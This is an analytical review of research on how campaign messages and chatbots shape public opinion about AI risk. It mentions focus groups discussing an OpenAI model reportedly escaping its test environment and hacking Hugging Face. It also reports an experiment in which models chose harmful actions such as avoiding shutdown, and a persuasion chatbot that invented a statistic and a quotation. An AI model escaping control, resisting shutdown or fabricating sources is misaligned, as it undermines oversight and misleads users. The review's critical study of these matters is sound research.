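Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people who come to believe AI could end humanity usually do nothing about it, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Several of the team work for organisations that campaign on AI or run campaigns for others.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they push the message away. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapid AI progress feel implausible even when they follow the argument. And people engage best with information they can relate to themselves, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The 1983 film *The Day After*, about nuclear war, did affect both opinion and policy, but Trippenbach and colleagues argue that its audience could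 relate to the subject because they knew about Hiroshima and many people still remembered bombed cities.

The first reason fits poorly with the headline experiments, in which people who read about catastrophe came to see it as more possible. If they had dismissed the message, their ratings should not have changed. The argument is stronger as a claim about how people act than about what they believe.

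Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, by showing 1,063 Americans sets of four and asking them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. This method only ranks messages against one another, so one theme has to finish last even if all six would persuade people to visit their representative's office. Respondents also did not have to do anything beyond choosing. Three messages is also a small sample for a theme. One badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental health theme's ranking, and a poorly written message about extinction could have done the same to existential risk.

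A British trial came closer to measuring action. According to the LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults in March 2026 to read about different harms and measured their willingness to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Environmental harm scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58 and extinction 14. The index appears to be relative to the top-scoring harm, so the last score doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. Extinction ranked low in both this trial and the American test, despite the different countries and methods. Job losses came first in the American test but well behind environmental harm in the British trial.

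The same post compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London, with a petition that collected over 1,800 signatures against a data centre in Pennsylvania. This comparison adds little, since signing a petition takes much less time than attending a march.

Some evidence points the other way. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the share of people who include AI when asked to list three possible causes of human extinction. An earlier post by the group, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, describes the method, an open question to about 300 people recruited online. The ten-point difference is larger than chance would usually produce with samples of that size. However, people who are aware of the risk may not act on it, and the question itself brings up extinction.

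Campaigners may be able to warn about both present harms and catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which one sequence of topics worked with conservatives and liberals of both sexes. The sequence began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then covered OpenAI's model escaping its test environment and hacking Hugging Face, and ended with catastrophe. ChatGPT's reply to Il Foglio discussed the dangers in much the same order.

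### A chatbot built to argue for existential risk

In an October 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, Mikhail Samin presented a chatbot that tries to convince people that AI might kill everyone ("x-risk-pilling" is slang for this). Users state their doubts and the bot answers them. Samin wrote that around a third of its responses were "basically perfect".

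After a reply, the bot asked how helpful it had been, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46. The scale mixes helpfulness with persuasion. A user might find an answer very helpful and keep the same opinion, and at least one person who gave a zero explained that they had already been convinced. The makers' website, AIGSI × AISGF, later presented the ratings as users moving "nearly halfway" towards a complete change of mind. The ratings can't support that, because nobody recorded what users believed beforehand and there was no comparison group. Samin also acknowledged in the comments that people who rate a reply may differ from those who don't.

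The commenter titotal objected that the bot made things up. In one conversation it gave a figure of 69% and a quotation, both supposedly from a paper that contained neither, and its links did not work. Titotal called it a "lying propaganda bot". Samin replied that in the same conversation the bot had also said that surveys do not show that most machine learning researchers expect extinction. He added that the page warns about invented links, that the false number resembled real ones, and that most conversations concern arguments rather than surveys.

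The reply answers the charge of deliberate deceit but not the charge of inaccuracy, which matters more to users. An invented statistic misinforms readers even if nobody intended it to, and in the debating study, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked whether the same method could persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. Samin said that the method depends on being right, but also that he keeps the bot's instructions private because someone could adapt them to argue for anything. These answers are hard to reconcile. The experiments on persuasion support the second answer, because chatbots in them have successfully argued for opposite sides of the same issue. They also make it likely that Samin's bot changes some minds. A proper test would be easy to run. It would ask visitors to estimate the risk, have half of them talk to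 the bot and the other half have a conversation about something else, and then ask everyone again.

### Default answers about chatbots

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) provides the best randomised evidence on default answers about AI. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. In the main condition, the models' only instruction was not to reveal their name or maker. Three-quarters of participants discussed a policy topic, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel. Six of the twelve policy topics concerned chatbots, with proposals on whether they should, for example, seem human, offer romantic relationships or use people's past conversations.

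The researchers compared these changes of opinion with those in deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens receives balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts, and completes surveys before and after. On the chatbot questions, opinions tended to move in the same direction after a conversation with a model as they had after deliberation among people (p = 0.01). The travel group showed no such pattern (p = 0.26). So discussing the topic, not just using a chatbot, seems to have moved opinions.

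How far opinions moved is less clear. Individual answers on the chatbot questions changed by an average of 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 10, counting increases and decreases alike. If half of the participants had gone up by 1.3 and half had gone down by 1.3, the figure would be the same, but average opinion would not have moved. Some of the change is also ordinary inconsistency, since people rarely answer a question identically twice. The figure therefore isn't comparable with the average shifts in persuasion experiments.

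Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences between the six models' effects, which is some evidence that no single developer was pulling users towards its own position. The models could still share a slant, since all six developers have an interest in how the public thinks chatbots should behave. Agreement with the deliberative polls counts against such a slant, although the polls on chatbots date from 2023.

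None of the proposals concerned extinction, loss of control or whether governments should regulate AI, and the researchers did not question participants again later. A person's view of whether chatbots should cite peer-reviewed sources may be much easier to change than their general hopes and fears about AI. The remaining studies are less relevant. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) had GPT-4o manipulate people in conversation, and one of the belief statements was that AI can provide emotional support, which concerns a use of AI rather than its dangers. Hou and colleagues tested reading packets about AI, but humans had written them.

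### Using a chatbot without discussing AI

Using a chatbot seems to change what people think of that chatbot more than what they think of AI in general. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*. They ran the study in April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot. Of the 220 participants, those who had a short conversation with a GPT-3.5 chatbot were afterwards less afraid of it and more realistic about its abilities. They were also less afraid of AI in familiar uses such as medicine, but their fears about more speculative uses and their hopes for what AI could do for society did not change.

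Two other small studies also found little or no change in attitudes to AI. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, people who knew they were getting support from a chatbot scored 3.50 on positive attitudes to AI before the conversation and 3.48 afterwards. With 55 people in that group, the study could easily have missed a small change. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* had 52 people chat with an AI companion over five days. They came to see more empathy in it, but their overall attitudes to AI stayed the same.

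Using AI appears to affect people's opinions of it most when they use it for emotional support. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to share it with an AI or a human stranger. Regardless of that choice, the researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The gap also appeared among people who had originally chosen a human. However, people rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had originally chosen the AI.

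Most of the change behind those two percentages was away from AI. The group sizes in the paper show that 68% of the people assigned to the AI had chosen it beforehand, so its share in that group rose by only about 2 points. In the human group, the share preferring AI fell by about 17 points, from 62%. The experiment's main effect was apparently to make people readier to confide in strangers, who turned out to be much less judgmental than participants had feared. Opinions of the AI also improved, since people found it considerably more supportive than they had expected.

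A longer study, conducted with OpenAI, is better evidence of a shift towards AI. In it, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked. The table gives the percentage who would choose AI for discussing personal issues.

| Daily conversations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Personal subjects | 31.6 | 43.2 |
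| Anything | 24.9 | 34.4 |
| Impersonal subjects | 20.2 | 19.0 |

A month of impersonal conversations had no visible effect, so familiarity with ChatGPT was not enough to change the preference. But the groups differed by up to 11 points at the start, more than random assignment would normally produce. The analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who disliked telling ChatGPT about their lives may have dropped out of the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, which partly addresses these problems.

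None of these studies examined whether growing attached to a chatbot softens people's views of AI's dangers. Preferring to confide in a chatbot does not show what someone thinks about technology policy. A person may tell ChatGPT about a divorce every evening and still want the government to stop OpenAI from building anything more powerful.

### The missing experiment

An experiment on default answers would need five groups. The first would ask a chatbot a broad question about AI's effects on society and read its default answer. The second would read an answer from the same chatbot that covered benefits, present harms and the disagreement over existential risk. The third would read the default answer presented as an article by a human author who had checked it and agreed to sign it. The fourth would ask the chatbot about travel, and the fifth would read the travel answer presented as a signed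 article.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary answer about AI and travel answer | What the chatbot says about AI |
| Ordinary answer and fuller answer | What the ordinary answer leaves out |
| Ordinary answer from the chatbot and from a human author | Who appears to be speaking |
| Travel answer from the chatbot and from a human author | Using a chatbot at all |

Participants would read answers instead of holding conversations, so that the researchers could give two groups the same text. The researchers should collect a few hundred ordinary answers and assign them to participants at random, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual answer.

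The main outcome would be concern about losing control of AI, averaged over three questions answered from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar three-item scale for political issues. Secondary outcomes would be support for regulation, trust in AI companies and concern about present harms. Researchers should take the first measurement at least a week in advance, among questions on other subjects, so that participants don't guess the purpose. They should also ask an open question about AI before naming any risk, to see whether the model's answers change what comes to mind.

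The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² × (1 − r²) / δ².

Here δ is the difference to detect, 2 points, which is close to the 2.5 that Shu and colleagues found for default summaries of history. The usual 5% significance level gives z₁ = 1.96, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference gives z₂ = 0.84. The standard deviation, σ, was 24.6 after the conversations in *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, so 25 is a reasonable guess. The correlation between people's first and second answers, r, might be 0.7. Then

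n = 2 × 2.8² × 25² × (1 − 0.49) / 2² ≈ 1,250,

or 6,250 people in all. Without the first measurement, each group would need 2,450. If the estimated difference came out at zero, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points, small enough to rule out an effect of 2.

The follow-up is the main reason the experiment needs so many participants. In Chen and colleagues' study of immigration, about 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. If the same happened here, a 2-point effect would shrink to 1.14 points, and detecting it would take 1,250 / 0.57², or about 3,850 people per group. If a third of participants didn't return, the researchers would have to recruit about 5,800 per group. Only the two groups in the main comparison, those who read the ordinary answer about AI and those who read the chatbot's travel answer, would need to be that large. With 1,250 in each of the others, the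 total is about 15,400, a fifth of the number Hackenburg and colleagues recruited to study political persuasion.

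## From individual answers to public opinion

A chatbot can change many minds slightly without changing public opinion, because the changes may fade, reach too few people or cancel one another out. The effect on the average opinion of a population is

aggregate shift = share exposed × average shift × share that persists.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of adults read slanted answers about AI, that their opinions move by an average of 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and that half of the movement lasts. The average opinion of the whole population then moves by 0.20 × 3 × 0.50 = 0.3 points.

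An ordinary poll can't detect a change of 0.3 points. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average from a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of 1.96 × 25 / √1,000, or about 1.5 points. Two polls would need about 109,000 respondents each to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. It could still matter, since it would turn an even split on a yes-or-no question into roughly 50.5 to 49.5. In the United States, more than a million adults would change sides.

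The average shift in the formula is a net figure. If a sycophantic chatbot makes enthusiasts 3 points more favourable to AI and an equal number of worried people 3 points less favourable, the average doesn't change, although the two groups end up 6 points further apart.

The formula also describes a single exposure. If someone received an equally strong nudge every five weeks, and 57% of the effect remained each time, as in the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, repetition would help the slant last, but the total effect would level off at 1 / (1 − 0.57), or about 2.3 times the effect of one nudge. The formula doesn't account for people who may pass on what they have read to others who never use chatbots.

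### Shared and independent slants

Using a mix of chatbots averages out only the slant that the models don't share. Suppose each model's slant is c + u, where c is common to all models and u varies independently between models, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. If people use M models equally, the average slant they encounter is c plus a remainder with a standard deviation of s / √M. If s is 3 points, the remainder is typically about 1 point for nine models and 0.3 for a hundred, while c stays the same.

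People use some models more than others, so the models' independent slants cancel out less. The effective number of models is 1 / Σw², where w is each model's share of use. If ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were the only chatbots, and people used them in proportion to Pew's figures for their reach (44%, 24% and 6%), the effective number would be about 2.1, and averaging would remove only about a third of the independent slant.

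Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models give very similar answers. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and compared the answers by turning each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. Two models independently described an iPhone case with the words "sleek, without compromising".

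Those percentages make the convergence look stronger than it is. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that the original study used answers to unrelated requests as its comparison, and such answers naturally have little in common. When they compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, the typical similarity was already 70% to 72%, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 80%, the threshold for convergence. Pairs in the original study exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction, but nobody collected human answers for comparison.

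Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But time was one of the topics with the least varied answers among the 12 they tested, and people might well choose a river too. A shared metaphor is also weak evidence of a shared opinion, though there is more direct evidence on AI risk.

### A consensus that people may not have

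The models in Kauk's study mostly put existential risk close to 10%, while researchers' answers ranged widely. Kauk thinks the models' estimates probably reflect published surveys and choices made in training. If the models all draw on the same few sources, querying more models adds almost no evidence. The standard error calculated from their standard deviation of 4.6 points (4.6 / √241, or about 0.3 points) would then overstate the precision of the average, because the formula assumes independent estimates.

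Kauk suggests that models may therefore convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. He did not test whether users draw that conclusion. If they did, average opinion might hardly move even as people's views converged. For example, if half the public put the risk at 0% and the other half at 40%, and everyone moved a tenth of the way towards the models' 10%, the first group would move to 1% and the second to 37%. The average would fall only from 20% to 19%, but the gap between the groups would shrink from 40 points to 36. Studies of chatbots' influence should therefore report how widely opinions vary as well as the average.

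### Evidence of homogenisation

This narrowing is an example of homogenisation, in which people's views or how they express them become more alike because they draw on similar sources. In the main review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025; published in Trends in Cognitive Sciences in 2026), Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani argue that models favour common patterns because their training rewards probable text, and that people who rely on models absorb those patterns. They believe the result is a drift towards the norms of wealthy, English-speaking populations.

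Much of the evidence Sourati and colleagues cite concerns writing. In one experiment, Indian participants who wrote with AI about subjects such as food produced essays more like those of Americans. In another, people using ChatGPT came up with more ideas than people working alone, but the ideas were more alike. In the experiment closest to public opinion, people wrote about social media with a deliberately slanted assistant and then gave survey answers that leaned the same way. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that the field lacks long-term studies of users, so the evidence that models make writing more uniform falls well short of showing that they narrow how people think.

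*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked for homogenisation across the web in a sample of English-language websites from August 2022 to May 2025. In months with more AI text, pages were more alike in meaning and more often positive in tone. AI pages scored 0.70 for positive sentiment, compared with 0.34 for other pages. The study found no significant evidence that writing styles had become more uniform, although 83% of the American adults in an accompanying survey leaned towards believing that they had.

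The monthly correlations are weak evidence, because AI text grew throughout the period and would correlate with anything else that grew. The difference in tone between AI pages and other pages is more informative, but AI pages may include more advertising, which is cheerful whether a person or an AI writes it. Similarity in meaning was also low, at 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for other pages, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

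### A possible feedback loop

If models share a slant on AI, it might reinforce itself. Text they write about AI could enter articles and webpages that people read. Survey respondents who let a chatbot answer for them would add the same slant to measured public opinion. Developers would then train new models on the articles, webpages and survey reports.

Model text has reached the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) estimates that 24% of the webpages an automated crawler can reach contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith et al., 2026), a Pew study, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July, and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Both teams used the same detector on the same archive, but Visokay and colleagues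 added a second detector and corrected for errors, including AI text that the detectors miss. They found less AI text on the sites that other sites link to most (11.6%) than on the most obscure ones (27.5%), so the share in what people read may be below 24%.

Newspapers also publish text written with AI. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, detected AI use in 9.1% of 186,000 articles from summer 2025. The share was 16.1% in science and technology, the section most likely to cover AI, but 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that seven disclosed the use of AI.

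A detector can't show whether a model supplied an article's argument or only tidied its prose, and none of these studies measured the opinions about AI that the text expressed. There is some evidence that a model's tone carries over into public writing. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) reports that petitions became modestly more positive after the platform added an AI writing tool.

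Some survey respondents also use models to write their answers. In a mid-2025 survey about drones, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) flagged people who copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who admitted using AI. These made up 8% of about 50 respondents on Prolific, a recruitment site for researchers, and 84% of a similar number on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Flagged respondents differed from the rest on six of nine opinion questions. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. The differences could come from a model's opinions or from careless clicking, since only 67% of flagged respondents passed a comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others.

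It is uncertain how far this distorts surveys in general. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues argue that nobody has shown substantial contamination by AI, and that people who warn about it conflate respondents who get help with their answers and automated agents that complete surveys on their own, which are much harder to deploy. PNAS rejected their letter, and one of them works for Prolific, but the distinction is sound. Even limited contamination could distort measurements of small effects. If models answered for 8% of respondents, and their answers were 20 points more favourable to AI than people's, the average would rise by 1.6 points without anyone changing their mind. That is more than five times the 0.3 points in the earlier example.

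Experiments support the final step, in which text about AI affects how later models behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on the same general text but varied the documents about AI, then had the models choose between a safe action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. The baseline model, with no added documents, chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AI, about 1% of the training text, cut this to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. After further training to make the models helpful and safe, the documents about good behaviour still made a large difference, but those about bad behaviour no longer made the model worse than the baseline.

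Other language models had written the added documents, so this directly demonstrates that model-written text about AI can change later models. However, the researchers made millions of documents for the experiment, and they tested how the models would act, not what the models tell users about AI risk.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe the whole loop mathematically. One model and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. The model gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the model's belief a weight of λ₂. People treat the model's answer as independent confirmation, although it partly repeats what they told it, and so they count their own evidence twice. The group becomes confident in a false value if

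(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. But if the model averages its users, λ₁ is 1 / (N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so people must trust the model more than themselves. The theorem also does not establish how far from the truth the group ends up.

Qiu and colleagues looked for the feedback loop in logs of real conversations and found sustained drops in the variety of users' messages after OpenAI released new GPT versions. In some cases, variety rose over time. A new version can also attract different users or tasks, so the drops don't show that people's beliefs had narrowed. Nobody has traced a claim about AI through the whole loop.

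### What regular users in Britain think

Surveys offer a more direct way to look for influence, by comparing chatbot users with non-users. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. They found that 77% felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% felt both. On a scale from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms), the average was 56.7.

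People who used chatbots at least weekly scored almost 19 points higher than the rest, after adjustment for age, gender, education and politics. They were also much less likely to be worried. Enock and Margetts cite a BBC and Ipsos study in which 35% of British adults used such tools weekly. If chatbot use caused the whole difference, it would raise the average score across British adults by about 6.6 points (0.35 × 19), which is 22 times the effect in the earlier example.

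But the same gap could appear even if chatbots changed nobody's mind. For example, if 50 enthusiasts each score 70 and 50 sceptics each score 40, and 40 of the enthusiasts and 10 of the sceptics use chatbots, then users average 64 and non-users 46. This 18-point gap comes entirely from who chooses to use chatbots. A third factor, such as working in technology, could also make people keener on chatbots and more likely to use them. Adjusting for age and education doesn't remove such differences.

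The sample is also a problem because Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, whose members are probably more at ease with technology than most people. About 68% of the sample used chatbots weekly. The questions were about chatbots, so the answers may not reflect opinions of AI in general.

Surveying the same people every few months would be more informative, because researchers could compare those who started using chatbots with similar people who didn't. An employer could provide an even better test by giving its teams access to chatbots in random order.

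### Whether opinion has moved as predicted

If chatbots spread optimism about AI, opinion should become more favourable as more people use them, but American data don't show this. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who use chatbots rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026. If starting to use a chatbot raised a person's score by 19 points, the average should have risen by about 3. But the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI barely changed.

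The trend by age fits the claim even less well. In Britain, younger regular users were more likely than older ones to use chatbots for every purpose surveyed. If American habits are similar, young adults should have become more optimistic. But since 2023, concern has risen among Americans under 30 and fallen among those aged 50 to 64.

The rise in concern counts against the idea that chatbots made the public much more optimistic, but it doesn't rule that out, because concern might have risen further without them. Several other causes also affected public opinion, and each should leave a different pattern.

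| Possible cause | Who should change most | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots' default answers | Frequent users, whatever their job or politics | Gradually, as use grows |
| News coverage | People who follow the news, including non-users | Soon after a burst of stories |
| Security incidents | People who hear of them, mainly on questions about control and hacking | Suddenly |
| Jobs | People looking for work or in exposed occupations | As hiring changes |
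| Election campaigns | Supporters of parties that take up the issue | Before a vote |

The jump in concern between 2022 and 2023 looks more like an effect of news coverage than of chatbots' answers. It came soon after ChatGPT's release, when many people had read about chatbots but few had used one. The later rise among young adults could reflect fears about work, since they are more likely to be looking for a first job and more Americans now expect AI to reduce employment. National averages over time can't confirm either explanation.

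Chatbots may even have added to the concern. A young person who asks about extinction and is told the chance is 10% could come away more worried. To separate the effect of chatbots from other causes, researchers would need to compare frequent users with non-users of the same age, in similar jobs and with similar news habits, and see whose opinions changed.
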